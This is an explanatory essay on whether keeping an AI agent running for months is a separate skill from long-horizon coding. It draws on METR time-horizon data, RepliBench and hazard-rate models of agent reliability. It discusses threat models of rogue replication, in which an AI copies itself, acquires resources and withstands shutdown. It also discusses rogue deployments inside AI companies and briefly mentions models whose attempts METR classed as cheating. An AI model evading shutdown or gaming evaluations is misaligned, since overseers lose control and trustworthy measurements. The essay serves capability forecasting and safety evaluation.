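# Whether AI self-maintenance is a distinct skill or ordinary long-horizon coding

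## What keeping an agent running involves, and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps instead of answering once. Most agents work on a task that a person sets and stop when they finish it. Some developers now leave agents running for weeks, and researchers who study AI risk ask what would happen if one ran for months with no human help. Such an agent would have to do self-maintenance, which is the work of keeping itself running when something in it or around it breaks or changes.

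Language models have become very good at writing software, and an agent is mostly software. It is an open question whether that skill is enough to keep an agent running or whether upkeep is a separate skill. The answer matters because safety researchers already use coding tests to judge how close AI systems are to running without people.

### What an agent depends on

The scaffold is the program around the model that calls it, gives it tools and stores its memory. The model and the scaffold run on machines that somebody has to pay for, and they reach the outside world through accounts. Each of these parts fails in ordinary ways.

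| Part | An ordinary failure |
|---|---|
| Model weights, or a company's model service | The provider retires the version that the agent uses |
| Scaffold | An update to a software library breaks one of the tools |
| Memory | An early mistake goes into the stored notes, and the agent later treats it as fact |
| Machines | A server reboots and one process does not come back |
| Accounts | An access key expires |
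| Money | The balance runs out and the provider cuts off service |

For most agents, a human sponsor pays the costs in the last row of the table. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider agents that would pay their own costs, and divide those costs into model calls, tools, cloud machines, transaction fees and retries after failures. An agent breaks even when its expected revenue is at least the sum of the five. Retries connect money to the other rows of the table, since an unfixed fault in the scaffold eventually raises the agent's costs.

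None of these parts is what the agent is for. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates an agent's goals from its operating conditions, the internal states it must maintain to pursue any goal. One of its examples is a self-driving car that navigates with a map several years old. Passengers ask the car to take them somewhere, and probably none will ever ask for a newer map.

### The four jobs of upkeep

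To keep itself running, an agent has to do four things: notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, repair the fault, and adapt when a lasting change in its surroundings makes previously correct choices wrong. A repair counts only once the agent has verified that the system is healthy again.

*Octopus Protocol* (2026) reports real cases of all four, from a persistent agent that writes control software for whatever hardware it finds and then keeps running to monitor it. On one computer, the agent had installed the wrong build of a library. It traced the failure to the library, reinstalled the right build and restarted, and the next call succeeded 58 seconds after it had detected the fault. Noticing was harder in another case. A server that the agent had generated was writing its log to a location the monitoring process did not read, so no error appeared. The agent correctly inferred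 from the lack of output alone that the server was crashing repeatedly. When a motor in the elbow of a robot arm was running hot, the agent adapted by writing a torque limit and a schedule of enforced rest, for hardware it had never encountered before. The developers did not deliberately inject faults, so these cases give no detection rate, and they would not include a fault that both the agent and its developers missed.

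An agent can also diagnose flaws in its own design. During a 23-day deployment described in *Springdrift* (2026), an agent found a flaw in a tool that let its sub-agents ask a human questions. The tool was sending those questions to the main loop as if the human operator had typed them. Nothing had crashed, and a restart would not have fixed the flaw. The developers chose this episode and four others from a log of 494 entries as demonstrations, so it is evidence that such diagnosis happens, but not of how often.

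### Where the question came from

The question grew out of concern that an AI system could copy itself and keep running outside anyone's control. In 2023 Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at the testing group ARC Evals (later METR), sketched a danger threshold called "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system crosses it if it can fund and create copies of itself and plausibly withstand attempts to shut it down, starting with a computer, internet access, a little money, and a copy of its own weights and scaffold.

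Two of Wijk's conditions concern upkeep. The system must install itself on new machines and deal with bugs. It must also adapt to "reasonable distributional shifts", roughly the changes expected over a year. Wijk's examples include a website that closes, a scaffold bug that could shut the system down whenever the model produces a particular token, and stored prompts that mislead the model. The system only has to handle a few of these at a time.

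Testing the whole threshold would be expensive and require many judgment calls, so Wijk proposed short, well-specified tasks as a stand-in. They included fixing a minor bug in a browsing tool and getting an old machine-learning model to work despite conflicts between software packages. These are coding tasks, and Wijk expected any system near the threshold to manage them because models train on so much code. But Wijk also thought that passing the whole set would be "far from sufficient", since the tasks did not test adaptation to obstacles. Much of the later dispute is about how large the gap is between passing such tasks and reaching the threshold.

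The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) turned the idea into a benchmark. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining model weights, obtaining money and computing power, copying onto new machines, and persisting there. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, where a task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at using well-defined interfaces, such as those of cloud providers, but struggled to set up "robust and persistent agent deployments".

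That result is several model generations old, and it did not measure upkeep alone. The persistence tasks combine maintaining machines with evading human control, and one requires the agent to build infrastructure to a fixed specification, not maintain it for months. The ten-attempt rule is reasonable for testing whether a task is possible at all, but an agent that botches a repair of its own scaffold may not get a second attempt. The Institute does not claim that passing every component would show the whole capability.

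Scores have risen since. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were still weakest at copying onto new machines and keeping access to them. Models have since improved quickly at copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time in a controlled test, against 6% for the earlier Opus 4. But a copying test ends soon after the copy starts, so it doesn't show whether the copy would still be running a month later.

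### The case that upkeep is ordinary coding

The strongest form of this position holds that upkeep is entirely software engineering. Nearly everything in the table above is software or controlled by software, and a script can renew even an expired key. The people who keep large online services running are engineers, and much of their work is writing programs to monitor those services. An agent that can build a complicated system can therefore build the monitor for it too. On this view, upkeep needs no separate training or tests, and models will become able to do it as they complete longer coding tasks.

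*Wactorz* (2026) describes a system in which agents write their own code and an ordinary supervisor program does much of the work of keeping them running. The supervisor monitors heartbeats, regular signals that a process is alive. When an agent crashes, the supervisor restarts it with its saved state, and after repeated crashes it waits longer between attempts, up to an hour, because outages usually end. When the same error keeps recurring, the supervisor passes the code and the error trace to the language model, which writes a fix, so the model's part is ordinary debugging. The design covers only the kinds of failure that its developers foresaw, and when an agent's code does not compile, the supervisor reports the problem to the user and takes no further action.

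Nobody seems to have explicitly defended the position that self-maintenance is ordinary long-horizon coding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, comes close to it in practice. One question in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was whether models were nearing "rogue replication", the ability to acquire and maintain the resources to run independently of humans and to evade shutdown. METR based its answer mainly on the model's time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an agent completes half the time. It projected that the time horizon would stay below 20 hours over the next six months, and judged that too low for rogue replication. Its examples of tasks above 20 hours include setting up a model service that is "robust to hardware failures", which is a maintenance problem posed as a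 coding task. METR's inference works only if coding skill at least partly limits how well a model can maintain resources.

METR does not equate the two. It treats the coding result as an upper bound because agents do better on software benchmarks than in messier settings; agents that solved hour-long programming problems also made "catastrophic errors stocking a vending machine". The 20-hour projection is out of date in any case. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts it classed as cheating.

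Recent progress favors the coding position, at least for upkeep that is easy to verify. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify. Some upkeep is similar. For example, it is easy to check whether a restarted server responds, but much harder to check whether the quality of an agent's decisions is slowly declining.

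### The case that upkeep is a skill of its own

The opposing position is that coding tasks leave out abilities that upkeep requires. By the time an engineer or an agent receives a coding task, somebody has already noticed a problem and written it down. There are often tests for whether the work is finished, and the task ends when it is. Without this help, a running agent has to pick out the one hour in thousands that needs attention, find causes that nobody anticipated, and make choices whose results may take months to appear. If bounded tasks never exercise these abilities, models could improve at such tasks for years without getting much better at upkeep.

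Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) come closest to holding this view in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, and they report measurements. They write, "Competence and self-maintenance are different properties of an agent system." In their experiments, an agent writes a program that carries out a task without calling the model at every step, then improves the program over several rounds. In some formats, the agent also writes checks meant to flag trouble. The researchers then freeze the program and change something in its environment. They count the program as failed if it keeps less than half of its original score, and record separately whether the checks raised an alarm and whether the agent could fix the program once somebody called it in.

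The checks that OpenAI's Codex wrote missed 52% to 89% of failures in four of the five task domains and caught all eight in the fifth. But when the researchers called Codex without telling it what had changed, it repaired at least 90% of these missed failures in the three domains where they measured this. One missed failure occurred in a submarine game that rewarded rescuing divers. The program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers made the divers swim away, and the submarine never reached another one, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

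This supports a narrower claim than that self-maintenance is a separate skill, because Codex had the ability but was not using it. The researchers added one paragraph to the instructions, telling Codex that only a broken check would call the agent back. With new programs, misses fell from 69% to 6% in the submarine game and from 95% to 0% in a domain where the program compiles daily reports. Defenders of the coding position can fairly argue that Codex did good work once its vague specification was made clear. But three open models got the same paragraph for the report task and still missed 84% to 100% of their failures. Cao and colleagues leave open whether Codex's better checks would keep working under other changes and over longer deployments.

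Other work on this side relies more on analysis than on measurement. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists "lifelong running" as a requirement separate from reliability and self-improvement, partly because an agent that runs indefinitely must keep to its objectives even as its accumulated experience tends to change them. Qu and colleagues write that the barriers to self-sustaining agents, such as long-horizon reliability and the instability of self-modifying systems, are "not resolved by scaling alone", but they do not call upkeep a distinct skill.

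### Three senses of "distinct", and a view in between

Part of the disagreement is about a word. "Distinct skill" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different test.

1. The ability sense: upkeep uses abilities that coding tasks do not exercise. To test it, take upkeep apart and look for a component, such as raising an alarm that nobody asked for, which coding benchmarks leave out and which good coders turn out to lack.
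2. The dissociation sense: models with equal coding ability differ in upkeep. This calls for many models measured on both, and for a spread in upkeep that coding scores do not explain.
3. The transfer sense: training a model on coding does not improve its upkeep. Only a training experiment can settle this, because models that get better at everything at once will show a correlation whatever the cause.

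One of these can be true without the others. Upkeep might draw on abilities that no coding test measures and still improve whenever models get better at coding, because the same training raises both. Coding scores would then still predict upkeep fairly well, and a forecaster could ignore the ability sense. Two models might also match in coding and differ in upkeep only because one developer trained for it. That difference would be weak evidence of what more coding practice would have done for the other model's upkeep.

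On an intermediate view, upkeep takes the same skill as coding but has to be far more reliable. An agent that fixes nine faults in ten does well on a benchmark, but in a year of running unattended it will probably meet one it can't fix. METR leans toward this view when it writes that rogue replication would take "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations".

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give this view its best support. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. One of their twelve metrics comes close to measuring upkeep. It is the success rate on tasks with injected faults, such as timeouts and error responses, divided by the success rate on the same tasks run normally, with a cap at 1. An agent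 that succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and 60% under faults would score 0.75. The metric covers only faults that occur while the agent is working on a task, so it does not test whether an agent would notice a problem when it had not been given a task. The study also did not include the newest generation of models, and the gap between reliability and accuracy may have narrowed.

The intermediate view, that reliability is the whole difference, predicts that agents will fail at upkeep in much the way they fail at coding, across all four jobs. It also predicts that these failures will become rarer as models improve, though later than benchmark scores suggest. The distinct-skill view predicts that failures will be concentrated in noticing and adapting, and will persist even in models that can fix almost any problem pointed out to them. Codex showed this second pattern under its original instructions,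 but most of it disappeared after one paragraph was added.

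## What the time horizon measures, and the case that upkeep is ordinary coding

People who expect models to get good at upkeep as their coding improves usually measure coding ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. The horizon has grown so fast that running unattended for a year can look like one more point on the same curve. Whether it belongs on that curve depends on how METR chooses its tasks and what it counts as a single task.

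### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The collection METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

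To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

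METR then runs the agent six times on every task, within limits on how much text the model may read and write, and human reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success *p* from the human time *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is the agent's ability, and β is how much harder a task becomes each time its length doubles. At 50% success the odds are even, so the left side is zero and the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the odds are four to one.

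For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.57, so the odds of success fall by a little over 40% with each doubling of task length. The model's predicted chance of success on a task of 5 hours 24 minutes is 36%.

A 50% horizon describes the average success rate across tasks of that length, not the odds on each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If repeated runs were independent, the runs should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of the sets, but they did so in 83%. An agent that fails to fix a fault at the first attempt will therefore often fail at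 the second too.

The time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in well under a day. Nor does the horizon measure how long an agent can stay in operation, partly because METR's staff do the upkeep during the test. The runs would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but METR often has to restart them because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Before the scored runs, staff also choose a scaffold and adjust it to remove spurious failures.

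A model's time horizon can depend heavily on its scaffold. In preliminary tests, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon below one hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own. An agent whose scaffold breaks may lose much of the ability it needs to repair the scaffold.

### Current values

METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds far longer tasks and more open-ended work that calls for judgment, at which models remain weaker than at coding. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main figures from the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6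 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in about a year.

The ability to finish tasks of that length is new. In January, METR researcher Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour time horizon (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

| Model | When METR reported it | Time horizon | Source |
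|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon rose about 17-fold in 15 months, which fits a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The growth rate is better established than any single value. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because it could do nearly every task in the collection, which left few long ones to test it. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR also estimated in March 2026 that other reasonable choices of curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

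Errors in the human times also make the horizons uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with those errors included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

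### Equal multiples of human time are not equally hard

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the formula's straight line with a flexible curve that all 26 models share. In a second version, they also gave each task its own hidden difficulty, estimated partly from which models had solved it.

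The curve came out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves on some families of tasks and predicted results on the others, both versions of the curve beat the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures.

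The correction is small for today's models, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest ones. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. *BRIDGE* (2026) used a similar method to fit a straight line to METR's tasks and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty, so the straight line is a fair approximation over the whole range.

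The reanalysis matters more for predictions about longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why tasks beyond the present range should stay on the line. The curve might flatten again, and agents would then move quickly from week-long to year-long tasks, or it might steepen. The chart's tasks stopped at 30 hours, so it can't show how difficult a year's work would be, and even the tasks in the November update are far shorter than a year.

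The formula assumes that a single ability, α, describes each agent. If upkeep drew on a second ability, two agents with the same α would have equal horizons but could differ widely at upkeep. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for judging whether horizons are meaningful includes whether one number for the agent and one for the task capture which agents succeed at which tasks, but they assume this and do not test it. The growth of the horizon is therefore not evidence against upkeep being a separate skill.

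Another item on the checklist is whether human time predicts difficulty at all. It does on METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relation on video-understanding tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Human time might or might not predict difficulty for upkeep. An engineer can replace an expired key in five minutes, but that time is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent to realize that an expired key caused a fall in its income. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, concludes that horizons are summaries of one benchmark "rather than measurements of a mechanism". A forecast about upkeep based on software horizons needs some reason to think that the software tasks and upkeep share a mechanism.

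### Why coding might be enough

The best reason to think upkeep is ordinary coding comes from METR's description of its longer tasks. Its typical multi-hour task is repeated debugging of a complex system, "where each fix reveals new problems" that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This closely resembles diagnosis and repair, two of the four jobs of upkeep. If week-long tasks are largely of this kind, agents that complete them have had a lot of practice at both.

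Coding can also turn the other half into a building project, like METR's example of a model service that withstands hardware failures. On the coding view, a year of upkeep is mostly one large build at the start, and ordinary programs do the work after that. A build of 20 or 30 hours is now within the time horizon.

This argument works well for faults that somebody can list in advance, such as dead disks and crashed processes, but less well for other faults. The supervisor program in *Wactorz* handled only the failures its developers had foreseen, and an agent that builds its own supervisor has the same problem. METR's example was also hypothetical, since METR estimated how long the task would take an expert but did not report running any agent on it.

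Another argument rests on the speed of progress. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, but it found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined. If agents' horizon for upkeep is a tenth as long as their horizon for coding, then at a doubling time of 3.6 months their upkeep is only a year behind. A hundredfold gap would take two years to close. A defender of the coding position can therefore grant that upkeep is harder and still expect agents to master it soon.

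The arithmetic works only if the other kind of work improves at the same rate, and some evidence suggests that messy work does not. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. With equal growth rates, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so the lag was getting longer. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the benchmark horizons were converted from another index of AI capability rather than measured by METR, and because research at an AI company is not upkeep. The direction of the gap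 agrees with METR's findings that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

### What METR concluded about rogue replication

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated an upper bound on the time horizon OpenAI's models might reach in the next six months. It resampled its data many times, and each time estimated the model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models were growing. It then projected each estimate forward, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model in-house before the release. Only 2.5% of the projections for April 2026 exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR used as its upper bound. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would also stay below 20 hours.

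A model at that ceiling would probably still fail more than half of tasks longer than 20 hours, and its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long. A rogue system would also have to avoid fraud investigators and the police while it ran. METR concluded that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to manage rogue replication within the six months.

Horizons have since passed that range. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, close to the ceiling METR had set for OpenAI's models two months later. A working week is twice the 20-hour line, although an error as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered could still put the true value just below 20 hours.

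Success at 20-hour coding tasks does not show that models can now replicate. METR inferred only that a system that usually fails at such tasks will not manage something harder. The UK AI Security Institute likewise treats failure on *RepliBench* as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but does not treat passing as evidence that it can. Once a model passes such a test, the result no longer provides evidence of safety and is only weak evidence of danger.

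METR does not seem to have published a new horizon threshold for rogue replication. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a related threat, agents inside AI companies that start running without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using its own evaluations, non-public information from the companies and an exercise in which testers played the attacker. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

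"Robust" here means able to survive a company's security and monitoring, so it covers hiding more than maintenance. Upkeep would also be easier inside a company than on the open internet, because a rogue agent could use machines that the company's staff pay for and repair. METR's judgment therefore does not cover how long an agent would last if nobody else maintained its machines.

Another argument for the coding position concerns why researchers test replication. If they chose it mainly as a vivid example of what a generally capable, autonomous system could do, the tests were always a proxy for general ability. A better measure of that ability would make them unnecessary, and the time horizon looks like one. METR's priorities partly fit this account. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary of a METR post on the threat,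 says that METR prioritized evaluating core abilities such as adaptation and general autonomy over a specific threshold for rogue replication.

The proxy argument is only partly convincing. Wijk's original threshold was about a particular danger, and the short coding tasks were the proxy for it. The summary also lists adaptation as something for METR to evaluate separately, and self-contained coding tasks do little to test it.

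### One long task or many short ones

A year of upkeep has no obvious place on METR's scale, because METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split into independent parts. METR counts solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one problem. For the same reason, it does not count searching an enormous text for a few relevant facts as a long task.

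Suppose a running agent meets one fault a week, and each would take an engineer an hour to fix. In March an access key expires, and in July a server reboots and one process does not restart. An engineer could fix the second fault without knowing about the first, so under METR's rule a year of such faults is about fifty separate one-hour tasks. On this reading, agents reached the required horizon in 2025, when GPT-5 passed two hours. The remaining question is how often an agent fails at tasks well within its range.

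METR's curve gives a rough answer. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed at about 95% of one-hour tasks, so it would fail to fix two or three of the fifty faults in the year. Each doubling of the horizon would cut the failures by about 40%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because METR finds that its curves tend to slope too gently and so understate success at the 80% level. The estimate also assumes that somebody has found each fault and written it up as clearly as one of METR's tasks, which may make it too optimistic. Whether an agent survives two or three unfixed faults depends on its hazard rate, the chance that it fails in the next unit of work given that it has not failed so far.

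Now suppose that the faults are connected. In March the agent stops a crash by holding a software library at an old version. In September a security update is incompatible with that version. Whoever fixes the September fault needs to know what happened in March, because simply updating the library would bring back the old crash. METR's typical long task is like this, with each fix making sense only in light of the earlier ones, so the hours add up to one long task. Fifty connected hours are a little more than a working week, so the year's upkeep is near the current 50% horizon. An agent would complete it about half the time, and the tasks it could complete four times in five would be several times shorter.

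That figure counts only the hours of repair. A full-time engineer who also watched the system would spend about 2,000 hours on it in a year, so the job is forty times longer if the quiet hours count. A 2,000-hour horizon is between five and six doublings from a 40-hour one, or about 20 months at the current rate. Agents would reach it in mid-2028 if the trend held and if longer tasks stayed on the line that Nguyen and Fithian found.

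Most of the quiet hours probably should not count under METR's rule, because fifty people could each watch the system for a week, much as they could divide up a long text. But dividing the work this way catches only problems that become visible within a week. If the agent's decisions get slightly worse every month, each of the fifty sees a system that looks normal, and only someone who compares January with October can see the decline.

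Even when repairs are connected, good notes can largely separate them into shorter jobs. Engineers hand live services over from shift to shift, and a log entry about the old library makes the September fault a one-hour job again. An agent relies on its stored memory in the same way. If the memory is accurate, the agent may do better than its horizon suggests, because METR times people who are new to a project, and they are slower than people who know it. If the notes are wrong, the agent starts the September repair with a false account of March and is worse off than someone new to the project.

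If upkeep is many short tasks, an agent should fix a given kind of fault as reliably in its tenth month as in its first. If upkeep is one long task, the agent's success rate should fall as old repairs and notes pile up, even though the model has not changed. METR's tasks cannot show which is true, because every run starts from a clean environment and ends when the agent submits its answer.

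## How reliable repairs must be for an agent to last a year

An agent that needs two repairs a week has to make 104 in a year. If a single failed repair ends its run, it must get 99.3% of them right to have even odds of lasting the year, and 99.9% for a nine-in-ten chance. Predicting a year's survival from METR's 50% horizon requires a rule for how quickly success rises as tasks get shorter than the horizon. Several such rules give similar predictions around 50% success but very different ones above 99%.

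### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It says that an agent's hazard rate stays constant throughout a task. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so METR's 50% horizon becomes the agent's half-life. If the horizon is *H* hours, the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is

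S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Both *t* and *H* are hours of human work, so an agent that has nothing to do runs no risk.

The rule follows from treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must complete. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The way the work is divided doesn't change the total risk, so six ten-minute tasks are together as risky as one hour-long task.

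Under this rule, the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon one seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data.

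Human success fell more slowly than the rule predicts. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give a success rate of about 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but he also suggested that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

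### A chance of failure that falls as the task goes on

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's rule. The hazard rises with time when *k* is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.6, each doubling of the time already worked cuts the hazard by about 24%.

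Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their *k* was no better than weaker models'. Hamilton cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this because the data are limited, especially for early models that failed almost at once.

Ord accepted the correction within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. Ord put the typical value of *k* at about 0.6.

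The correction raises the predicted success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. Both curves pass through 50% at the horizon, so the one that drops more slowly after that point must drop faster before it. Most repairs are short, so the correction lowers their predicted success rate.

A *k* below 1 can arise even if an agent gets no safer as it works. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail and does not use the time of the failure, so the fitted *k* comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of tasks could produce the same curve. If some tasks are riskier per hour than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be the safer ones, so the average hazard will seem to fall with length even if it is constant within every task.

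### A year of repairs

A worked example shows how much the choice of curve matters. It makes the following assumptions:

- The agent meets 104 faults in a year, and each would take a skilled person an hour to repair.
- Somebody has already found and described each fault.
- Each repair is a fresh start, so under the Weibull curve the hazard goes back to its high initial value.
- The agent gets one try, and any failure is fatal.
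- The horizon is 40 hours, roughly the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra.

With a constant hazard, the agent succeeds at one repair with probability 2^(−1/40), or 98.3%, and at all 104 repairs in the year with probability 2^(−104/40), or about 16%. With *k* = 0.6, the probability of success is 2^(−(1/40)^0.6), or 92.7%, for one repair and about 0.04% for all 104. Lowering the success rate of each repair by less than six percentage points therefore makes the agent about 400 times less likely to last the year.

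METR's own logistic curve falls between the two, if GPT-6 Astra has the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Curve | One repair | 104 separate repairs | One connected task of 104 hours | Horizon for even odds on the separate repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 98.3% | 16% | 16% | 104 hours |
| METR's logistic | 95.4% | 0.8% | 31% | about 440 hours |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 92.7% | 0.04% | 29% | about 2,300 hours |

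The two middle columns compare treating a year's upkeep as one long task with treating it as many short ones. With a constant hazard, the chance of lasting the year is the same either way. Under the Weibull curve, an agent that carries its understanding from one repair to the next has a 29% chance of lasting the year, while one that starts from nothing each time has almost no chance. If the falling hazard is real and not just an effect of mixing tasks, memory greatly helps an agent that has to maintain itself.

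A constant hazard would best support the view that upkeep is ordinary coding. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would reach 104 hours in about five months, which under a constant hazard would give an agent even odds of lasting the year. Reaching even odds would take a year under METR's curve and 21 months under the Weibull curve. These longer waits favor the intermediate view, that upkeep takes the same skill as coding but at much higher reliability. They do little to support the view that upkeep is a distinct skill, because every failure in the example is a failure at a one-hour technical job that somebody has already specified.

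The value of *k* is uncertain. At 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for the best models, survival rises from 0.04% to about 7%. The fits also only cover models up to early 2026, so applying any of these values to an agent with a 40-hour horizon is an extrapolation.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

The example depends on how often agents fail at tasks far below their horizon, which a 99% horizon would measure. METR does not publish one. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks or a different choice of method could also change the result greatly. METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% horizons, but a similar trend would not determine how far below them it starts.

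For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under a constant hazard and about two minutes with *k* = 0.6. The existing data are not enough to show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart where failures are very rare would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR had 228. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

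In its March 2026 study of modelling choices, METR compared both curves, among others, by how well they predicted each model's results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best, and the Weibull did about as well as most of the others.

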